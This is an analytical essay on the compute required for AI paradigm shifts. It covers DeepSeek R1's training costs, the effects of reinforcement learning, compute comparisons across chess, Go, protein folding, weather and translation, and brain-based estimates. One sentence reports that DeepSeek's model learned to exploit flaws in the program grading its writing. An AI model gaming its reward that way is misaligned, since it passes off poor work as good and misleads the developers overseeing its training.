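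A random model would succeed more often if the reward depended only on a short final answer. It would guess a one-token answer correctly once in 50,000 attempts. But the reward would then reinforce the lucky guess and the meaningless text before it.

In Go, the new method replaced pretraining. AlphaGo Zero skipped the stage of imitating human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attribute the difference between Go and language to the far larger number of possible actions in language. But size alone can't be the reason, because with about 250 legal moves per turn there are roughly 10⁴⁸⁰ possible sequences of 200 Go moves, compared with 10²³⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens. How often an untrained model gets a reward probably matters more. When two players who move at random finish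 a game of Go, one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero had a reward to learn from in its first game.

Training without human games didn't save compute. AlphaGo Zero's first run used about 300 times as much training compute as AlphaGo, although it also produced a much stronger player.

### What DeepSeek spent on each stage

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published figures on the compute it used to train a base model and the reasoning models built from it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applied to only the parameters in use, the 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets a similar figure, 2.9 × 10²⁴, from its own formulas.

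*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without first training it on worked examples. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem, for a total of 5.3 million graded answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek also made R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on selected examples.

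DeepSeek measured all this in hours on H800 GPUs.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | 100% |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.5% |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |

Everything DeepSeek did after the base model took 147,000 hours, about 5% of the total. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took less time than extending V3 to longer texts. (These figures leave out earlier experiments, including trials of the reinforcement learning method on a smaller model.)

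The share is smaller still in FLOP. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's answers at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and at 65,536 near the end. If every answer had reached the cap, the run would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of pretraining, at 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, the share would be about a quarter of a percent. The share of GPU-hours is higher because a model generates its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle.

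Reinforcement learning added 4% to the compute used for pretraining and raised the score from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain nobody would expect from 4% more pretraining. The compute requirements of the two stages add up, but the second stage's benefit was far out of proportion to its compute, as we would expect if their effects multiply. DeepSeek similarly explains that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

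Even before reasoning models, additions that needed little compute had produced large but uneven gains in pretrained models. Davidson and colleagues found this in 2023 for OpenAI's instruction training. R1's gains were also uneven. DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can grade an answer, because the model learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored it.

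DeepSeek's ratio dates from the early days of reasoning models, before developers greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning. The right figure for a forecast also depends on who is building the system. DeepSeek already had the V3 base model, so training the reasoning models took only another 147,000 GPU hours. A company without a base model would have needed about 20 times as many hours to follow the same route.

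### Does the same training help a better base model more?

DeepSeek's figures come from one base model, so they can't show how much R1-Zero would have gained from a worse one. Shen and colleagues tested this with their small chess models, using 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They fitted the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt with

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

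C is the reinforcement learning compute. L is the base model's loss after pretraining, N its number of parameters and T its number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g gives how many points each tenfold increase in C adds.

g rose with the amount of pretraining text, with a correlation of 0.84. If the two stages simply added, it would be the same for every base model. Larger models also improved slightly faster than small ones trained on the same amount of text. After a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, a model's score followed its pretraining loss very closely.

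A difference in slope can greatly change how much compute is needed. Suppose a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 4 points to a weak base model's score and 8 to a strong one's. Gaining 16 points then takes 10,000 times as much compute with the weak model, but 100 times as much with the strong one.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model with a billion parameters on mathematics. They saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then applied reinforcement learning to each. The versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. But the formula doesn't always hold. On easy chess puzzles, the strongest models were already close to the maximum score, so extra reinforcement learning could add little.

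They also used the formula to find how best to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning should get about 20% of the compute for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. These shares are far above R1-Zero's, which suggests that DeepSeek could have usefully spent more on reinforcement learning, though the results come from chess models thousands of times smaller and may not carry over. Within pretraining, the best balance between model size and amount of training text stayed close to the Chinchilla rule, so a forecaster could keep using the old scaling law for that stage.

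### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning may give a model new abilities or only make it better at using abilities it already has. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving the base model many more attempts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and measured how many problems it could solve on the first attempt and how many it could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

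| Training steps | Training problems, first attempt | Training problems, within 256 | New problems, first attempt | New problems, within 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's success on the first attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found similar results with other models in mathematics, coding and questions about images. One base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. They conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

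With enough attempts, a model could get an AIME problem right by guessing. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. Of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution. The same pattern appeared in coding, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

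If they are right, only pretraining can widen the range of solvable problems, and reinforcement learning reduces the number of attempts needed to solve them. Reinforcement learning could still reduce that number much further. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left a gap of more than 40 points between the share of problems the trained model solved on its first attempt and the share the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

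Making many attempts also helps only if someone can tell which one is right. When DeepSeek took GPT-4o's most common answer out of 64, the model's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt. An ability that appears once in 256 attempts may help very little in ordinary use until further training makes it reliable.

The main weakness of the experiment in the table is its small set of problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, while R1-Zero went through roughly 208,000 problems 1.6 times. Repeating a small set may have narrowed what Yue and colleagues' model could do. Its scores on new problems barely improved after step 150, which fits that explanation. But repetition probably isn't the whole explanation, because other teams' models, trained on other problems, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues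 leave open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base model.

Longer training has had mixed results. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with reinforcement learning for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The models kept getting better at solving puzzles on the first attempt, but the share that the larger models solved within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. On hard puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely instead.

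Shen and colleagues count the first of these changes as a discovery, but Yue and colleagues might not, because a model that plays a move 1% of the time has a 92% chance of playing it at least once in 256 attempts. The two teams therefore disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. The BoxNet result of Cheng and colleagues is harder to attribute to an ability the original model already had, because the trained model solved problems that the original had failed in all 1,024 attempts.

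Shen and colleagues describe two other replies. Yuan's team argues that reinforcement learning combines a base model's skills into new ones. Sun's team found that it did so abruptly on some problems and failed completely on others.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training has trouble reaching new problems because there are no successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, that falls to 0.16%, or about one group in 600. A run like R1-Zero's, which visits each problem once or twice, would learn almost nothing directly from problems that hard. It might still reach them indirectly, if practice on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones. A curriculum orders training problems by difficulty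 to help with this.

This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable and occasionally adds new ones. Pretraining requirements have fallen for tasks the base model can already sometimes complete, but forecasters have much less reason to expect a fall for tasks it never completes.

### Distillation and who pays for the first model

In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's outputs. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 example answers, including some 600,000 reasoning examples from a partly trained version of R1, and used them to train six smaller models. The examples average 5,355 tokens, and each small model trained on them two or three times. By the 6ND rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model this way takes about 4 to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while pretraining V3 took 6,000 to 9,000 times as much.

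Yue and colleagues found that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Learning from a stronger model had widened the range of problems it could solve, while reinforcement learning on the same base had not.

The low compute requirement applies only after someone has trained the large model, and the small model also needs its own pretraining. A forecast of when an ability will first appear must therefore include the large model's compute, but a forecast of how soon other developers can copy the ability can leave it out. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer also benefited from an existing system, since it learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

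Compute accounting can also become circular. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, then used a model from the R1 series to train the finished V3. The company reports only 5,000 GPU-hours for that last stage, far too few to include training the R1 model.

Some of the compute behind V3 may have been OpenAI's. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately include AI-generated text in V3's pretraining data, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and V3 may have learned from them. If it did, DeepSeek's figures understate, by an unknown amount, the compute a developer would need without earlier models to learn from.

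## Have successful new paradigms used more compute or less than the methods they replaced?

Whether a new paradigm uses more or less compute than the method it replaces depends on the field and on which compute one counts. AlphaZero used more compute than the chess engine it beat, while the transformer used less than the LSTM systems it beat.

In most fields where a comparison is possible, the new method needed less compute than the old one to match the old method's best result (compute at equal performance). But the first system that clearly beat the old method usually took a larger training run than the old method had (compute of the first success), and later systems, built as developers scaled the new method up, took larger runs still (compute at the later frontier). A fourth measure, compute per use, is the inference compute for one move, one translation or one forecast.

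### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can study the folding by simulating its physics. A computer calculates the forces on every atom of the protein and the surrounding water, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one millisecond takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps. D. E. Shaw Research built a special-purpose supercomputer, Anton, for this work, and in 2010 it reported a one-millisecond simulation of a protein with 58 amino acids. Folding@home, which divides simulations among volunteers' computers, passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2020.

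DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, is a neural network that learned from protein structures measured in laboratories. It predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the protein's sequence and related sequences in other species. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives 1.2 × 10²² operations as the highest figure in its protein data, which is what 128 chips would perform in 11 days at a constant 100 trillion operations per second each. But each chip has two cores, so 128 cores are only 64 chips, and chips rarely run at full speed. A more realistic figure is 2 to 4 × 10²¹ operations, which Folding@home could have performed in about an hour.

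AlphaFold 2's network takes around a minute on one GPU, or at most about 10¹⁶ operations, to predict the structure of a protein with about 400 amino acids. (Finding the related sequences takes extra time on ordinary processors.) A millisecond simulation of a small protein in water takes 5 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming 10⁹ per step, which is a rough guess. The simulation therefore takes 50,000 times as many operations as the prediction. Training AlphaFold 2 took about as much compute as four to eight such simulations.

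But the two methods don't solve the same task. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, while a simulation shows how the atoms move and can estimate how fast the protein folds. Anton's millisecond run even started from the known folded structure. AlphaFold 2 therefore saves a great deal of compute for a biologist who wants only the shape, but it has no compute-equivalent gain over simulation in general.

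### Weather forecasting

Numerical weather forecasting divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. According to Thompson and colleagues, doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much compute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) shrank its boxes from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, which by that rule took about 13,000 times as much compute.

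Learned models predict the weather without solving the equations of atmospheric physics. GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead. Google DeepMind trained it on 39 years of weather data for four weeks, using 32 TPUs. It makes a 10-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU, while ECMWF's main physics-based forecast took around an hour on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

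Some of that lead could have come from blurring. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to smooth out features whose position it can't predict. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount most improved their scores, and GraphCast still scored better on 88% of the tests.

ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports accuracy gains of up to 20% and about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. But AIFS uses a 28 km grid, while the physics model uses a 9 km grid. By the eightfold rule, running the physics model at 28 km would take about 30 times less compute, so much of the saving may come from the coarser grid. However, the coarser grid would also make the physics model less accurate, while AIFS is more accurate on many measures.

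AIFS has not replaced the physics model and isn't better at everything. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) found in *AIFS* that it predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physics model but their strength worse. When ECMWF (2025) launched a version of AIFS that produces 51 forecasts at a time, it called the physics version "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, as Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026) reports.

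The savings also look smaller once training is included. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, estimated energy use from published running times and chip power, because no energy measurements are published for operational weather systems. Their skill score compares five-day forecasts of one pressure-related variable, where a perfect forecast scores 1 and predicting the long-term average for the time of year scores 0.5.

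| Model | Skill | Training energy | Energy per five-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Keisler's model, 2022 | 0.849 | 37 kWh | 0.00006 kWh |
| ECMWF's physics model | 0.878 | no training run | not established |
| Huawei's Pangu-Weather | 0.886 | 62,000 kWh | 0.0004 kWh |
| GraphCast | 0.900 | 2,900 kWh | 0.0011 kWh |

Keisler's model came close to the physics model's accuracy after five and a half days of training on a single GPU. Pangu-Weather took over 20 times as much energy to train as GraphCast and was less accurate, so some early training runs used far more compute than necessary.

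The same method gives a rough estimate of how long AIFS must run to save as much energy as its training used. Lang and colleagues trained it for about a week on 64 GPUs, which used about 3,000 kWh. A 10-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one GPU, or about 0.012 kWh. If a physics forecast uses 1,000 times as much energy, or 12 kWh, AIFS would make up for its training after about 260 forecasts, or two months at four forecasts a day. Over a year, the physics model would use 5 to 6 times as much energy as AIFS, including the energy used to train AIFS.

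Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, estimate a larger saving, of 21 to 1,273 times over a year of use. The difference may come from different assumptions about the physics model's energy use. The comparison also depends on whether it is with one forecast or a whole set. Rieutord and colleagues say that training takes considerably more energy than a physics forecast, while *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) notes that training one early model, FourCastNet, took about as much energy as one set of 50 physics forecasts.

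None of these totals includes the compute used to produce the training data. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that learned models mostly train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with its physics model, and start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of current conditions. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that an official at NOAA, the American weather agency, attributes much of the skill of the agency's own AI models to such data. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes ECMWF's current tests of forecasts made directly from observations, which would not need a physics-based starting point.

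Developers of AI weather models are already using some of the saved compute for larger models and more forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast averages 50 forecasts and uses about 270 times as much energy as one GraphCast forecast. Google's WeatherNext 3 is 2.4 times larger than its predecessor, according to RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026). *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) predicts a period of rapid growth.

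### Machine translation

Before 2016, Google Translate used phrase-based translation. This kind of system uses pairs of translated sentences to learn which short phrases correspond, then searches for the combination of phrase translations that fits the original and reads most naturally. Google replaced it with GNMT, the LSTM system that transformers later beat. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors in GNMT's translations than in the phrase-based system's on several major language pairs, according to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016).

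GNMT took about a week to train, and Vaswani and colleagues estimate that training it for English to French used 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. I found no comparable figure for the phrase-based system, but a rough calculation suggests that it needed far less. Its training begins by matching the corresponding words in each pair of sentences. The public English–French collection used to test GNMT has about 36 million pairs. Assuming 25 words per sentence, ten passes through the data and ten operations for every possible pair of words, this step takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. Even if the rest of the training took a thousand times as much, GNMT would have used tens of thousands of times more compute than the phrase-based system.

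GNMT also took a lot of compute to run, and Google had to store the network's numbers at lower precision to make it fast enough for a public service. We don't know how well a phrase-based system would have translated if its developers had found a way to use 10²⁰ operations, so we also don't know how much compute GNMT saved compared with a phrase-based system of equal quality.

### Seven transitions compared

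| Transition | At equal performance | First success | Later frontier | Per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: hand-tuned search to self-play | More | Far more: about 10²² operations of training | Mixed: the top engine combines fast search with a small network | More |
| Go: random playouts to networks with search | Probably less per move | More: 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training | Far more: 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training | More with search, less without |
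| Vision: Fisher vectors to deep networks | Less, after two to five years | 5 to 16 times more | Far more | Probably less for a single pass |
| Language: LSTMs to transformers | Less, by at least sixfold | Less: a seventh as much for German | Far more: about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 | Similar for short texts |
| Protein structure: simulation to AlphaFold 2 | Not comparable | 2 to 4 × 10²¹ operations of training | No estimate | Far less, for the shape alone |
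| Weather: physics to learned models | Probably less within a year | More than a single physics forecast | Rising | About 1,000 times less energy |
| Translation: phrase-based to neural | Unknown | Almost certainly far more | Rising | Probably more |

The four columns can lead to different answers within a single row, as they do for vision. Forecasting when an ability will first appear requires knowing how much compute the first success used, which may be much more than the compute at equal performance.

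### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers an explanation for why winning methods end up using so much compute. He argues that researchers plan as if the compute available to them were fixed, so they improve their programs by building in human knowledge. This helps at first, but progress levels off. Meanwhile, compute keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the methods that rely on built-in knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

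Sutton's claim is about which methods win in the long run. He expects the winner's performance to improve faster as compute increases, but his argument doesn't determine how much compute a new method needs to overtake the old one. It could be a tenth of what the old method used or a thousand times as much.

Vision and Go fit Sutton's account well. Chess fits less neatly. Deep Blue won through massive search, as Sutton says, but Stockfish 8 later reached the same level with a tiny fraction of that search by using better hand-designed methods. Weather forecasting also fits only partly. Physics models contain a great deal of human knowledge, yet they kept improving as compute grew. According to Lam and colleagues, these models couldn't improve directly from the large archives of past weather. Learned models could, and they beat the physics models while using less compute per forecast, so data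 may have mattered more than compute.

### How much progress came from compute?

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure compute's contribution in five fields by comparing the performance of past systems with the computing power each used.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F smaller error, three days ahead | 73–94% |
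| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

These percentages don't measure how much of the progress compute caused. Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so comparing performance with compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. In chess, the average rating rose by 37.6 points a year while computing power grew 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Dividing one trend by the other gives about 270 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, close to the reported 242. The result would be the same if better algorithms had produced half of the rating gain.

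Thompson and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since they credit the gains in weather forecasting to computing power and "the algorithms needed to harness it". They argue that compute causes improvement, citing the fact that engineers test this directly. NOAA, for instance, checks whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before it asks for a faster computer. Such tests show that compute helps, but not how much of the gains came from compute and how much from better algorithms.

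Hippke estimates that better chess algorithms were worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, which suggests that they contributed more than the remaining 12%. Compute in Thompson and colleagues' chess data grew by a factor of 10⁸, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms would account for 20 to 27% of the combined gain, even though Hippke's estimate covers only part of the period.

The protein result is the least reliable, because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to estimate compute, and Thompson and colleagues had to guess the first AlphaFold's compute from that of a different program. Compute explains the smallest share of the performance gains in Go, where the methods changed most, as one would expect if new paradigms can raise performance without a matching rise in compute.

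### Faster growth after 2010

Training compute grew much faster once deep learning became the dominant approach. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the compute used to train 123 notable systems. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every 6 months afterwards. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 50 and the second by about 1 million.

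"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found no sudden jump in compute when deep learning arrived. Compute began to grow faster, which suggests that the new method gave developers a reason to buy more of it than they would have bought because of falling hardware prices alone. A separate group of very large systems, paid for by large companies, appeared in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. They used 10 to 100 times more compute than other systems of the time.

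The estimate for the years before 2010 comes from only 19 systems. Sevilla and colleagues also chose the very large systems by intuition and justified the grouping afterwards, so they aren't confident that these form a separate trend. Their data track the compute developers used for notable systems, from the first successes to later frontier systems. Because the abilities of these systems changed greatly over the period, the data can't show whether deep learning raised or lowered the compute needed for a fixed ability.

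### Does scaling continue where the old method stopped?

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that a paradigm shift need not delay advanced AI much. He says past paradigms let scaling continue after the old method stopped using compute efficiently. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try ideas they already have, after which progress would resume from the same point at the same rate. He says it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT mostly because developers had to scale it up, but today's laboratories could give a new method enormous compute at once.

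He also expects a new idea fairly soon. Transformers are nine years old, and he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that here puts the chance of waiting more than t further years at 9/(9 + t). This gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and 50% within nine. The rule relies on a single interval, so it is weak evidence about when the next paradigm will come.

Some earlier transitions support the claim about scaling. Fisher vectors were gaining less accuracy from each increase in size when AlexNet overtook them, and random playouts in Go probably had shrinking returns before AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues' data also show no jump in compute when deep learning began, which suggests that it started from roughly the amount developers were already using.

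But the old methods were often still improving with more compute. OpenAI moved to reasoning models although GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its pretraining compute would predict. In climate simulation, which uses physics models related to those for weather, Colfescu and colleagues found that the typical error fell by about 13.5% with each doubling of compute across three successive generations of models. Weather researchers still adopted learned models, which initially used far less compute per forecast. So laboratories do pursue new methods while the old ones still scale, contrary to what Alexander expects.

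New paradigms have also changed the rate of progress. AlphaGo was far stronger than the best earlier program, and training compute doubled more than three times as often after 2010 as before. Extrapolating the old trend through either shift would have underestimated the progress that followed.

The wait can also be much longer than a few months. Computer Go research began around 1970, but programs improved rapidly only with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. Laboratories today have more researchers and more untested ideas, but the history of Go shows that a field can progress slowly for decades even as its computers improve.

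### The missing failures

The seven transitions in the comparison are an unusual sample of new methods because all of them succeeded. A method that saves compute on small problems but stops improving with scale rarely becomes a paradigm. Two-layer Fisher vectors, for example, probably took less compute to train than AlexNet, but researchers moved on to deep networks. If the comparison included every such method, new ideas would appear to need less compute on average and to benefit less from additional compute. This selection partly explains the large compute budgets at later frontiers, because developers keep scaling only the methods that keep improving with more compute.

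Looking only at successful methods also leaves out those that needed more compute than was available at the time. Researchers were using convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, more than twenty years before AlexNet. A survey of successful methods made between those dates would have missed the approach that later dominated computer vision.

The sample is also small. In six of the seven transitions, the first success took a larger training run than the old method, although the physics models had no training run. If the seven were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to over 99%. They are not independent, because every new method was a neural network running on similar chips, and some of these networks came from the same laboratory. The seven could reasonably count as one large shift towards neural networks across several fields,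 followed by a smaller shift from one kind of network to another.

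## Could the next paradigm need far less compute?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks a future paradigm will make it possible to train and run human-level AI on a single gaming computer. If he is right, extrapolating from today's language models overestimates the compute requirement by several orders of magnitude, and suitable hardware has been on sale for years.

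### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes made this case in 2025, starting from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards the cortex as a single learning algorithm that starts from a random state and works much the same way throughout. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what it does. He concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm AI researchers haven't found.

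He expects it to be fairly simple. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which must describe the whole body as well as the brain, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans later used the same brain design to develop farming, science and rockets, which it had not evolved for.

Byrnes doesn't believe language models will ever pass his test for human-level AI, which is to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He therefore considers their compute curves irrelevant to human-level AI, just as the LSTM's curve didn't describe the transformer. He guesses that the new method would need "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch, and a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

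The cortex shows that such an algorithm is possible, but Cotra's lifetime anchor is based on the same fact and gives 10²⁸ FLOP. A short description in the genome doesn't show that the algorithm needs little compute, because a short program can take a great deal of compute to run. AlphaZero's learning rules are simple, but its self-play took about 10²² operations. Byrnes's low figure depends on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs.

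### From synapses to a graphics card

Byrnes explains his estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who counted the signals crossing the brain's synapses and estimated how many FLOP it would take to reproduce the effect of each one.

| Quantity | Carlsmith's range | Byrnes's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
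| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | nearer 0.1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| FLOP per second for the brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Byrnes thinks programmers could then cut compute by perhaps another factor of 100 by writing the brain's algorithm directly for a chip instead of imitating its neurons. He gives the example of old video games. Perfectly emulating a 3-megahertz Nintendo console from 1990 took a 3-gigahertz computer, but less exact emulators ran the same games well enough at 25 megahertz. Exact imitation can therefore be very wasteful, but we can't infer from this example how wasteful it would be for a brain, and Byrnes says he offers no justification for the figure of 100.

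Even without that saving, the top of his range is near the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second of an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with this card could run a human-level AI at human speed, once developers had spent a few years making the method efficient. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, over 3,000 times the card's speed.

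Training on one card is a stronger claim. Byrnes notes that a child needs about 20 years of brain computation to become an engineer. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, and an RTX 4090 would need 24 years to perform it. With the unexplained hundredfold saving, it would need about three months. Byrnes expects training on a single card to take many months, so he needs either most of that saving or an AI that wastes much less of its training than a person does of their upbringing. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. At full speed, ten of Nvidia's H100s could perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in 23 days.

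A single card could be fast enough but have too little memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books, and in 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090. He kept his 75% estimate. It might still hold, partly because, as he had argued, most memories are inactive at any moment, so the card may not need all of them at once.

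Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-based estimates, thinks training would take around 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required, not the speed. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill 1,250 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A commenter on the post adds that an RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, while few of the brain's synapses are active at a time.

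These are strong objections to the claim about one gaming card, but they don't raise the compute requirement to the level of today's largest systems. By the estimate given earlier, OpenAI had about 400 times as many GPUs at the start of 2025 as Cannell's argument requires.

### People learn from much less data

People need far less data than AI systems do. Frank (2023), a psychologist, points out that people can pick up a new task from a few examples, after much less experience than even the smallest large language models have had. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is between 50,000 and more than a million times as many.

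Evolution may have done some of the learning in advance. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good learning algorithm and useful rewards, but the genome is too small to hold the learned content.

The brain's size may also help, since larger models learn more from each token. The Chinchilla scaling law puts a limit on this effect:

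loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. When a developer divides compute optimally between them, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. In an infinitely large model, the middle term, A/N^α, would be zero, so the model could reach the same loss with fewer tokens, by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the original Chinchilla values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that factor is about 8.5. Patel gets roughly 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

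A method that needs less data doesn't necessarily need less compute. Suppose, very crudely, that the brain were a transformer with 10¹⁴ parameters, one per synapse. By the 6ND rule, training it on 200 million tokens would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 170 times less than GPT-4. But Patel puts a person's total sensory experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Training on 100 billion would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4. The gap in data could therefore mean a large saving in compute or none.

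Patel thinks sensory data matters little, because blind and deaf people become just as intelligent with much less of it. If so, the lower figure is the better guide.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) directly disputes Byrnes's view, arguing that most ways of closing the sample efficiency gap between deep learning and people would take more compute. People bring years of experience to each new task. In one experiment the paper describes, players took under 2 minutes to finish a simple video game, but over 20 minutes when the experimenters disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them.

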